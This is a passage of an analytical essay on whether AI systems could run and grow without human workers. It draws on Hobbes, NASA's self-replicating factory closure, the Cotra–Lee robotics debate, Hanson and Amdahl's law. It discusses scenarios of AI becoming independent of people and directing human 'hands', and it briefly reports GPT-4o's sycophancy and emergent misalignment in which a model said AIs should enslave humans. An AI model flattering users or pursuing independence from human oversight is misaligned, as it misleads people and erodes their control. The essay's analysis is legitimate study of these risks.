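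From the speed-up, we can estimate how much research would slow without the AIs, but not how much it would slow without people. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If so, losing the AIs would cut the pace by roughly 40%. Research at Anthropic would have reached parity only if the AIs could keep up about 60% of the present pace by themselves. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work about twelvefold. AIs could multiply people's work by that much and still get stuck without them.

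### People who supply only hands

Cotra and Lee discussed a harder case for the removal test. Cotra imagined a population of AIs that relied on a small number of people for unskilled physical work. The people would wear cameras on their heads, and the AIs would tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee thought something like this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He also thought it would take many more people than the thousand Cotra suggested, and hoped those people would refuse.

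These people are building-blocks, because if they vanished, nobody would climb the telephone pole to replace the broken cable, and the system would eventually stop. But the system hardly depends on who they are or what they think. Replacing one earpiece wearer with another who is just as strong and careful should leave the output the same, whereas replacing a judge, who is also a building-block, will change some verdicts.

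To describe a person's place in a system, we therefore need to apply the removal test and also ask what would happen if we swapped the person for somebody else with the same physical skills. Most jobs fall between the judge's and the earpiece wearer's. The officer who delivers a summons, in Flint's example, decides little about the lawsuit. Many warehouse workers already follow instructions from a headset about which shelf to visit, but even they make some decisions, such as putting aside a box they notice is leaking. A real earpiece wearer would also see and feel things that the camera missed, and an AI that relied on this would be relying on human judgement.

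The opposite case is an official who must approve every decision an AI makes, and always does. If the official vanished, the system would stop, because the rules require a signature. But changing the rules would be enough to remove the official from the dependency set, without any new technology.

These cases matter for Flint's argument because human building-blocks limit a system in two ways. It cannot run without them, and nobody can tinker with their minds. In the earpiece system, the first limit remains, but the second matters much less because software makes nearly all the decisions. Such a system could become much better at planning, trading or designing machines while still needing people for physical work. It would improve more slowly at laying cable, where the number and speed of its workers set the limit. Flint's condition that a system have no human building-blocks is stricter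 than his conclusion requires, because a system's power could start to grow in the way he describes once people no longer did the thinking, even if they still did much of the physical work.

### Older pictures of institutions as machines

Philosophers described institutions as machines made of people long before computers existed. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man". The magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and sovereignty is the soul that gives it life and motion. Hobbes said that people are both its material and its makers. Because people die, a state needs rules of succession, which give it what he called an "artificial eternity of life". A dependency set lists jobs rather than individuals for the same reason, because an office continues after the officer has gone, although Hobbes assumed that another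 human being would always fill it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more interested in how an organisation uses its people. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he argued that people whom an organisation uses as "cogs and levers and rods" are parts of a machine, and that it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He regarded armies and corporations as such machines. Hobbes had thought that people needed the artificial man to keep the peace, but Wiener thought that using people as cogs degraded them. The earpiece wearer would have been a clear example for him. He thought that giving someone a purely repetitive factory job, which needs only a minute part of a human brain, was almost as bad as chaining them to an oar.

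In the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), the historian Lewis Mumford used the word "megamachine" for the huge workforces that the kings of ancient Egypt organised to build the pyramids. He meant the word almost literally. The nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, roughly, as a combination of resistant parts that together transmit force and do work, and Mumford argued that thousands of labourers with specialised tasks under one command fitted this definition. The megamachine also needed scribes and officials to carry orders down and reports back up. On Mumford's account, people built machines out of human beings thousands of years before they had engines, and later inventors replaced the human parts with mechanical ones.

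Mumford probably exaggerated how machine-like the workers were. Work gangs left painted names inside the Great Pyramid, including one that translates as "Friends of Khufu", after the king who commissioned it. This suggests the workers had some pride and identity of their own. But Mumford's history shows that an institution can keep its structure while its parts change from people to machinery, as also happens in Critch's story.

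The political theorist David Runciman connected these ideas to modern AI in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that states and corporations are artificial agents that people built to do things no individual could, such as borrow money over centuries or fight wars on a vast scale. They act and make decisions, but they don't have human feelings or a human lifespan. Runciman calls their rise the first "singularity", a term usually used for a future in which machines surpass human intelligence. He thinks much depends on how states and corporations will use AI.

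Runciman's account makes AI look less like a break with the past than Flint's does. If people began handing over control of their lives to states and companies centuries ago, replacing the clerks with software continues an old process. Flint could accept this and still say that the replacement matters, because people can tinker with the software.

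## What a system would need to run without people

Flint's fourth premise is that systems with power over the future and no human building-blocks may soon be possible. He did not describe the work such a system would have to do for itself. Ajeya Cotra did in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, when she proposed *self-sufficient AI* as a milestone. Such AI could maintain and copy itself without people, and she counts the chips, power stations, factories and robots behind the AIs as part of it.

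To meet this definition, a system needs machinery already in place as well as intelligence. Suppose AIs knew how to run every power station on Earth, but people still did the maintenance and had installed no robots. If those people died, the AIs would have to get robots to the power stations before the grid failed. Cotra thinks they might struggle, though she doesn't rule out an ingenious solution. She doesn't mind that the definition depends on deployment, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it.

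### The work to be done

A system running without people would first need to make its own repairs. Disks fail, pumps leak and roofs let in rain, and a data centre that nobody mends will lose its machines one by one. Cotra compares this work to a living body's constant maintenance of itself. If the hardware were like today's, she imagines AIs would do the work by operating swarms of robots.

The same robots would have to maintain the power supply, and how much work this takes depends on the source. A gas-fired power station needs a steady flow of fuel, so the robots would have to maintain the wells and pipelines as well as the turbines. Solar panels need no fuel, but the panels and the batteries that store power for the night eventually wear out.

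Repairs use up spare parts, and spare parts need raw materials. For chips, Cotra mentions the specialised mines that produce quartz pure enough for semiconductors. The AIs would have to turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines, which project extremely fine patterns of light. They would also need new buildings for the finished chips and new power stations to run them. They could put this off for a while by making their software more efficient, so that they could fit more copies of themselves on the existing chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

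Robots would do all this physical work, so the system would have to make them too. Because robots contain motors, sensors, batteries and chips, the robot factory depends on the chip factory, which in turn depends on robots.

Finally, the system would have to deal with problems nobody had prepared it for, such as a mine running out, heat and pollution from the AIs' own industry damaging their equipment, or a geomagnetic storm threatening the grid. Cotra thinks that to keep growing for long, the AIs would have to discover new science far beyond what people know now. She suggests that they might end up running on microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Surviving for a few decades would require much less invention.

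### Closure

These jobs form loops, and engineers who design factories for space have long studied whether such loops can supply everything they need. They use the term *closure* for the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that a self-reproducing system can supply for itself.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), uses a simple example to show why closure matters. A robot whose only skill is putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot can "reproduce" easily, but only because somebody else has done nearly all the work.

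A system needs three kinds of closure to fully reproduce itself. *Matter closure* means it can obtain and shape all the materials it is made of. *Energy closure* means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy. *Information closure* means it can direct the whole process itself. If operators on Earth steered a lunar factory's robots, the factory would lack information closure even if it mined all its own materials and machined every part.

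For each kind of closure, the team also asked about type (*qualitative closure*), amount (*quantitative closure*) and speed (*throughput closure*). A factory fails on type if it cannot make ball bearings. It fails on amount if it can make them but lacks the materials to make enough for a copy of itself. It fails on speed if it makes one motor a week while its robots wear out two.

The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed". Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across and produce 100 tonnes of its own components a year. The team chose a 100-tonne seed partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because some of the equipment could not get much smaller. An acid-leaching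 plant, for instance, had a minimum workable mass of about a tonne. The team's estimates for the individual components added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, and it described the numbers as crude.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put closure, the share of itself that a factory could make, at 90–96%, although the factories they covered made other products and did not copy themselves. The remaining 4–10% would consist of light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers called these "vitamin parts" because the body needs vitamins only in small amounts but cannot make them.

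Filling these gaps is hard because every new machine has parts of its own. If the factory can't make ball bearings, the designers add a machine that can, but now the factory must also be able to make that machine. Suppose that each part on the list requires, on average, r new parts that were not on it before. A design that starts with P parts then needs

P + Pr + Pr² + … = P / (1 − r)

parts in total, provided r is less than 1. With 1,000 parts to begin with, r = 0.5 gives 2,000 and r = 0.9 gives 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that it must end somewhere, because the industrial economy on Earth contains a finite number of kinds of machine and already makes all of them. But they did not know how small a complete set of machines could be.

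### The last few per cent

Let c be the share of a new factory's mass that the existing factory can make. The rest, 1 − c, must be imported, so each imported tonne supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new factory. The table applies this to a factory that starts at 100 tonnes and doubles every year.

| Share made locally (c) | New factory per imported tonne | Imports in year 1 | Imports in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
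| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 2,048 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 1 tonne | 512 tonnes |
| 100% | no limit | 0 | 0 |

If the factory makes 99% of what it needs instead of 96%, it imports a quarter as much, but its imports still double every year. They reach 512 tonnes in year 10 instead of year 8. As long as the factory makes less than 100%, whoever supplies the rest can stop it from growing.

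The last few per cent of closure also require the most soil. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own machinery. A design with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used would need about three tonnes to obtain them all, mainly because some are so rare on the Moon. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Both designs could reach 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less. The team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle but that importing the last 5–10% might make better economic sense.

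Percentages of mass can also overstate independence. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that a factory which makes 99% of its own mass may still depend completely on the last 1%, if that includes its electronics, seals or catalysts. The paper recommends measuring how long a settlement can keep going after deliveries stop. By this measure, a factory with ten years' supply of spare chips is more independent than one with a month's supply, even if neither can make chips.

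For an AI system on Earth, the missing input is human work rather than imported parts, because people and machines together already mine every material and build every machine that the economy uses. The NASA team described an industrial nation as a kind of self-replicating organism made of both people and machines. If machines do a share c of the work, each hour of human labour supports 1/(1 − c) hours of work in total. Suppose that producing AI takes the work of 50 million people. If machines did 99% of it, 500,000 people would still be needed, and if the industry then grew tenfold without further automation, it would need five million. As with the lunar factory, the average doesn't show which jobs remain. A few hundred people who repair lithography machines might matter more than thousands of cleaners if nobody else could do those repairs.

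### Independence by stages

A factory does not have to be complete at the start. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that begins with machinery unable to copy itself and, over six generations, becomes able to make all its own equipment. In the slower of the paper's two main cases, people land only 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years.

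The first shipment weighs less than eight tonnes. It contains small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth operate by remote control. These machines build a second generation from alloys so poor that each machine has to be 2.5 times as heavy as in the first. All the second generation's electronics come from Earth.

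After that, the machines gradually improve. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics but still imports its chips. The fourth makes 95% and builds lithography machines around imported chips, so that the fifth can make its own chips. The local share then rises to 99%, and reaches 100% in the sixth generation. By the end, the Moon has 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, people land 41 tonnes and the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model without local chip-making, the mass of imported chips grew exponentially. Although chips are tiny, launching them cost too much within a few decades.

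Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough", and some of its assumptions are generous. They assume that each 3D printer produces half a kilogram an hour, while commercial printers at the time produced 0.10–0.15. At that speed, a generation could take up to ten years instead of two, although casting parts in moulds would help. They left out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators on Earth. Above all, they expected that within a couple of decades robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, which would already remove most of the obstacles to self-sufficient AI.

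Information closure comes last in this model. People steer the early generations directly and supervise the fourth and fifth, and even the sixth has only "nearly full autonomy". If everyone on Earth disappeared halfway through, the industry would have chemical plants and refineries but no chips.

Some designers try to reach closure sooner by leaving out the parts that are hard to make. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes mechanical robots that build their helpers from asteroid rock with eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends simple machines made from common minerals. This approach suits AI less well because AI runs on chips, which are among the hardest things to make. AIs could perhaps use cruder chips than today's, as Metzger and colleagues expected their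 lunar industry to do at first, but then the AIs would think more slowly or fewer copies could run.

An AI industry on Earth could also become independent in stages, taking over one job after another while people did the rest. But there would be less pressure to finish than on the Moon, where every imported kilogram has to arrive by rocket. A company on Earth that needs a person for one awkward task can usually hire one.

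### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is fifty years. They debated the question in 2026 and disagreed mainly about robots.

Lee has reported on robots for years and has learned to expect delays. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing students their lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back more than any missing invention. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but Lee expects the company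 to need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. He thinks that once somebody has a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human worker, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce the hundred million or billion needed.

Lee doesn't think such a robot is close. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so AIs have no such data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars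 use lasers and radar because their cameras see less well than human eyes. Lee acknowledged that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

Repair may be the more serious problem. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot might need a new elbow motor every week. To put Lee's point in terms of closure, suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work, and other robots need 20 hours to mend it, including the time to make the spare parts. The robots then have 80 of every 100 hours left for other work. If the repair takes 100 hours, they have none left, and the population can only maintain itself. If it takes longer, the population shrinks. This problem is hard to see at present because people do the repairs.

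Lee also expects the cheapest arrangement to keep some people involved. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do 90% of a task for much less than a humanoid costs, as long as somebody brings it the parts. Firms would keep hiring people for the scattered odd jobs, and he guessed that even a society in which AI made all the decisions would need tens of millions of workers. Cotra thought thousands might be enough, because she expects general-purpose robots to learn many of these jobs together, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time.

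The other dispute was about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, since thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AIs on much of this work, because automating it would be profitable. She also expects AIs to become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

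Cotra's first reply depends on whether automating the work would pay. Lee doubted that a chip factory would run much faster without people, and thought that saving their salaries would be a modest gain. Cotra and Collier answered that the gain would come from being able to build more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, can supply, and new plants in America lack trained workers. This is a good argument for automating chip factories, but a weaker one for automating the production of the thousands of ordinary products they use. A firm that makes valves for a chemical supplier has no special reason to remove its last few workers. Cotra's forecast therefore depends on general-purpose robots becoming cheap enough for such firms to buy anyway.

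Robots might not be the only way for a system to run without people. Cotra can imagine very intelligent AIs directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which would bypass much of today's industry. Lee thinks this could take decades, and notes that people can build airliners but are nowhere near building a bird. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* points out that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but have rarely worked out how difficult particular inventions are, such as self-replicating space probes.

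Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs, and Lee did not dispute this. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track how the number of people it needs changes. If her forecast is on course, machines of some kind should take over more of the chain in the next few years. Lee would look specifically at humanoids. If robotics advances quickly but factories make few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people still do something robots can't easily replace.

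### Why people overestimate self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson argued that futurists overestimate how self-sufficient future technologies will be. ("Autarky" means economic self-sufficiency.) His examples include space colonies, tiny factories that can make anything, and a lone computer program that improves itself until it can take over the world. In each, a small unit does for itself what the whole world economy does now.

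Hanson thinks that evolution explains the mistake. Our cells make most of what they need, and for most of history people lived in small tribes that did the same. The worldwide division of labour is recent, and our intuitions don't yet account for it. It made people rich because specialists who work near one another get better at their work, and the gains far exceed the cost of moving goods. Hanson doubts that people will choose to build self-sufficient systems, since a small unit that trades with everyone else will nearly always do better than one that doesn't. He doesn't say that such systems are impossible.

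His argument is strong against a lunar colony or an AI in a single building. It is weaker against Cotra's scenario, in which the AI population could be as large and as specialised as the present economy, with mines in Chile, chip factories in Taiwan and ships between them. Such a population would be independent of people while keeping the division of labour. Nobody would have to choose self-sufficiency as a goal. Thousands of firms could each automate their own work to save money, and the last human job might disappear as a result. Freitas and Gilbreath described something similar in 1982, writing that an entirely automated national industry would in effect be a self-replicating system, whether or not anybody had set out to build one.

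Hanson's warning still applies. When people picture an AI that runs by itself, they tend to think of a data centre and perhaps a power station, and forget the firms that make parts such as valves. His forecast about software has held up less well. He expected people to keep building software for narrow purposes and leave tasks that need broad common sense to human workers. Language models now have much of that breadth, though no machine yet has similar breadth in physical work.

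### Robots and plans in late 2026

Companies have begun to test robots on the first job in Cotra's list. *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) relays an Ars Technica report that Meta is testing robot arms from three firms in its data centres. The arms swap network cables and switch the power to servers off and on. One anonymous worker said that an arm from Kinova could take over up to 80% of the workload if it succeeded. By the arithmetic above, each remaining technician could then look after five times as much equipment, but the arms would not replace the people who make the cables.

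The trials are at a very early stage. According to *Dans les coulisses de l'initiative de Meta*, on the French site Developpez, the robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots can have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't pick out green status lights.

Information on the other jobs is less precise. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agreed that factories were making humanoid robots. Cotra put the number at thousands or tens of thousands and said the robots were not very useful yet. Lee's impression was that chip plants had already automated most of their routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines. Cotra said a researcher ought to find out how automated TSMC was.

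Companies' plans go much further than what they do now. In June 2026, the American company Hyperscale Data said it would put humanoid robots to work in its Michigan data centre, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026). Its subsidiary planned to start production with 30 robots in the third quarter.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a far larger plan on a podcast in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that he called self-replicating data centres "within grasp" and said that OpenAI would direct its robotics programme towards building data centres. AI would control robots that ran chip factories, made turbines or solar panels, and put up the buildings. This covers much of Cotra's list, although in Constantin's account Altman did not mention mining or say that the system would work without people.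 He said the aim was to produce a lot of cheap computing power.

The interviewer, John Collison, asked whether permits and parts were holding up data centres more than a shortage of labour was. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, which would solve the parts shortage "over a long period of time". He also said that memory makers were slow to build new factories, despite high prices, because they remembered almost going bankrupt after building too many. Robots could make a new factory cheaper, but its owners would still have to believe that they could sell what it made.

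## Whether humans are the part that cannot be improved

Even on Cotra's forecast, people will do part of the work in every powerful system for some years yet. This matters to Flint because people are good at improving what they can tinker with (premise 2) but cannot tinker with minds (premise 3). *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* gives these premises only a few sentences and does not explain why some things are easier to tinker with than others.

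### What tinkering requires

To improve something by trial and error, people have to be able to change part of it, measure whether the result is better, and then copy the change or undo it. If they can't undo a change, each experiment risks making the thing permanently worse. A success they can't copy improves only the one object they changed.

An aeroplane wing meets all four conditions. In 1901 the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel because their gliders had produced less lift than they expected. They tested about 200 model wings of different shapes, measuring the lift with a balance made partly from bicycle spokes. A bad shape wasted only a scrap of metal, and they used what they learned from the good shapes in their next glider.

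A human mind meets the first two conditions only in part. Teachers and doctors can change minds with lessons, drugs or surgery, but they can rarely change one ability without affecting others. Measuring the results is slow, and nobody can find out how the same pupil would have done with a different teacher. Some changes are permanent. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and no one could put the tissue back. Nobody can copy a mind either. A hospital with one brilliant surgeon has to train the next one from the beginning, which takes years and may not work.

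Researchers avoid some of these problems by experimenting on groups. They can teach fifty classes one way and fifty another, then compare the exam results. But they can copy only the teaching method afterwards, and every new pupil still has to go through it.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers save copies during training so they can go back to an earlier version, and can run the finished network on thousands of machines at once. They don't need to know what any particular weight does, just as the Wright brothers didn't need a full theory of lift to build a working aeroplane.

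Measurement is harder. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version had done well in the company's tests, but it flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they wrote. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. A change can also damage seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. Its answers on other subjects then sometimes included harmful advice or the view that AIs should enslave humans.

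| | Aeroplane wing | Human mind | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a part | Reshape a model | Teaching, drugs or surgery, often with side effects | More training, often with side effects |
| Measure the result | Quick, in a wind tunnel | Months or years | Quick, but only for the behaviour that engineers test |
| Undo a failure | Discard the model | Often impossible | Reload a saved copy |
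| Copy a success | Build another from the drawings | Teach each person separately | Copy the file |

Minds and networks differ most in the last two rows, where premise 3 is strongest. Altering a network can be as unpredictable as altering a mind, but little is lost when an experiment on a network fails, and one success is enough to improve every copy.

### The brain as a protected level

An earlier idea related to Flint's third premise appears in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, available on the website Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky was interested in processes that find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Car parts put together at random would almost certainly not make a working car, so the existence of cars needs explaining. Human intelligence and natural selection can both find such designs.

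Yudkowsky separates the process that designs from the things it designs, in both evolution and human invention. Natural selection produces cats, which are far more complicated than it is, but cats don't redesign natural selection. A few products of evolution, such as sexual reproduction, did change how evolution worked, and biologists divide the history of life by them. Similarly, each human discovery makes others easier, but the brains that make the discoveries have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls the brain a "protected" level, by analogy with a program that runs other programs, which cannot alter it.

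Yudkowsky also considered education. He thought writing and science were powerful enough to shape history, but believed that they changed the brain itself only slightly. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not automatically begin to reason by it. All the self-help books of the twentieth century could not turn a randomly chosen reader into Einstein, whose advantage Yudkowsky attributed to a few genetic quirks. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would be useless, which suggests that the brain contributes much more to science than the instruction does.

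However, Yudkowsky treats the brain as the inventor that improves other things, while Flint treats it as a component of the thing people are trying to improve. A judge is a component of a court but may never invent anything, while the engineer who designs the court's software may never enter the building. Yudkowsky's essay ends with an AI that rewrites its own design, so no inventor remains protected from change. Flint's argument only requires removing the human components, and human engineers can keep making improvements with the same brains as before.

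Robin Hanson replied on 23 June 2008 in a post called "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism". According to a later LessWrong summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that the most dramatic changes in history came from events that altered the process of design. He thought that history could test this claim and that its predictions seemed to be false. When the two debated that November, Yudkowsky quoted Hanson's list of the last three strong transitions: humans, farming and industry. The list includes farming, which is a way of getting food, but omits writing and science, which are tools for thinking.

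A commenter on the same LessWrong page defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the effects of writing should take longer to appear. A better plough raises the next harvest, but a better way of recording what farmers have learned raises harvests only after it helps people design better ploughs. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a long delay can explain almost any missing jump.

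Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought an invention's importance depended only on whether it changed the design process. Multicellular animals, for instance, opened up a huge range of new body plans without changing how evolution works. Changes to evolution itself are rare because each one also has to benefit the creatures that carry it within a generation or two. Hanson accepted that such changes may be larger than others on average, but said much else matters too, such as how many new possibilities an invention opens up.

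On either view, human power grew enormously while the brain stayed much the same. A civilisation can evidently become far more powerful even if one of its parts is never improved, and anyone defending premise 3 has to explain why.

### How much people have improved

Minds have also changed somewhat. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education added between one and five IQ points. Some of these studies compared pupils before and after a country raised its school leaving age, so the result is not just due to cleverer children staying at school longer.

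Average IQ scores also rose for most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, put the rise at about 2.8 points a decade, using tests of nearly four million people in 31 countries. This probably overstates the change in ability, since it implies that an average person from 1910 would have scored about 72 by the standards of 2010, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Scores on abstract puzzles rose about twice as fast as scores on tests of acquired knowledge, so part of the gain probably comes from greater familiarity with such puzzles. The rise has ended in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the scores of Norwegian conscripts peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell, even when they compared brothers.

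Writing, science and better organisation have probably done more than either of these trends, but mostly by improving what surrounds the mind. A ledger lets a clerk keep track of thousands of debts without improving the clerk's memory. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The plants began to record faults, maintain their machines and organise their stock, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. This shows that a system made of people can improve a good deal while the people in it stay the same. This is consistent with Premise 3, which concerns only the parts that are minds.

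Embryo selection acts on the mind more directly. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produce several embryos, and a company reads the DNA of a few cells from each. The company adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict how the resulting children would differ, and the couple then choose which embryo to implant. Two American companies, Nucleus and Herasight, began offering predictions of intelligence in 2025.

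The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the best score, compared with choosing at random, is roughly

gain = z × r × 15 / √2

Here z depends on the number of embryos (about 1.5 for ten), r is the correlation between the genetic score and actual IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less from one another genetically than strangers do. If r is 0.4, the best of ten embryos should gain between six and seven points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), using weaker predictors, estimated about 2.5 points. The formula somewhat overestimates the gain, because some embryos do not survive and because scores often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

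About one American baby in forty is born through IVF. Even if every one of them gained six points, the average for all babies would rise by only 0.15 points. A child whose parents choose an embryo in 2026 will not start work until the 2040s, so no one could see before then how well the choice had turned out at work. Embryo selection is therefore a kind of tinkering in which each round takes a generation. Flint allows that AI might shorten the process by finding some other way to alter minds.

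Premise 3 should therefore say that human minds improve slowly, rather than that nobody can improve them, and add that nobody can copy an improved mind. The revised premise shows only that existing systems contain parts that improve much more slowly than the rest. This is enough for Flint's purpose if one slow part can hold back a whole system.

### What one fixed part costs

Suppose that a job takes people half of the total time and machines the other half, one after the other. The machines double in speed every two years, and the people stay as they are. After ten years the machines are 32 times as fast, so the job takes

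0.5 + 0.5/32 = 0.516

of its original time, which makes it 1.94 times faster. People now account for 97% of the time. Even if the machines took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast as at the start. If both halves had improved at the machines' pace, it would be 32 times faster.

For any job in which people take a share h of the original time and the machines become m times as fast,

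speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

If the human part of a task takes a fraction h of the total time and cannot be sped up, making the rest m times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor that approaches 1/h as m grows. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a calculation that they can share.

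| Human share at the start | Speed-up after 10 years | Speed-up after 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 24 | 91 | 100 |
| 0% | 32 | 1,024 | none from people |

Whether people can't improve at all or only improve slowly makes little difference here. If they became 0.5% faster every year, the job in the first row would be 2.04 times as fast after ten years instead of 1.94. After fifty years, its ceiling would rise from 2 to about 2.6. Giving machines more of the work helps much more, since cutting the human share from 50% to 10% immediately raises the ceiling from 2 to 10.

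The formula describes the speed of one job rather than the total amount of work. A court system whose judges can't read any faster can still hear more cases by appointing more judges. This adds human parts without improving them, and each new one needs twenty years of upbringing and education. It also doesn't help with work that people must do in sequence, such as an appeal that can't begin until the trial has ended.

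### Machines and workers since 1950

To find out whether a whole economy behaves like this job, we need to know how quickly machines have improved compared with the people who work alongside them. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated this for the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They published one version of the paper in January and another, with different numbers, in March.

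Their model treats production as a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling soil and planting seed. Either machines or workers can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation means switching a task from workers to machines. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, total output is

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights αᵢ reflect how important each task is, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better products. The number σ describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below 1, which makes every task essential. A farm harvests nothing if nobody tills the soil, however much planting it does. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In January they set σ at 0.5, which reduces the formula to Z / Σ(αᵢ/Yᵢ), the same form as the calculation for the job above.

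They applied the model to private business as a whole and to agriculture from 1950, and to computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987. They took the figures for output, workers and machinery from government statistics. There are no statistics on which tasks machines were doing in a given year, so the economists asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each task at different dates. On these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Each year, firms automated an average of 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

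For private business, the January calculation starts with labour productivity, which grew by 2.4% a year. Part of this growth came from automation itself, because when machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, this added at least 3.3 points a year, so workers' skill at each task, together with the general factor Z, must have fallen by at least 0.9% a year. Yet total productivity, meaning output relative to all the labour and machinery used, rose by 1.2% a year. About 35% of income went to machinery, so machines must have improved faster than workers by at least (1.2 + 0.9) / 0.35, or about six points a year.

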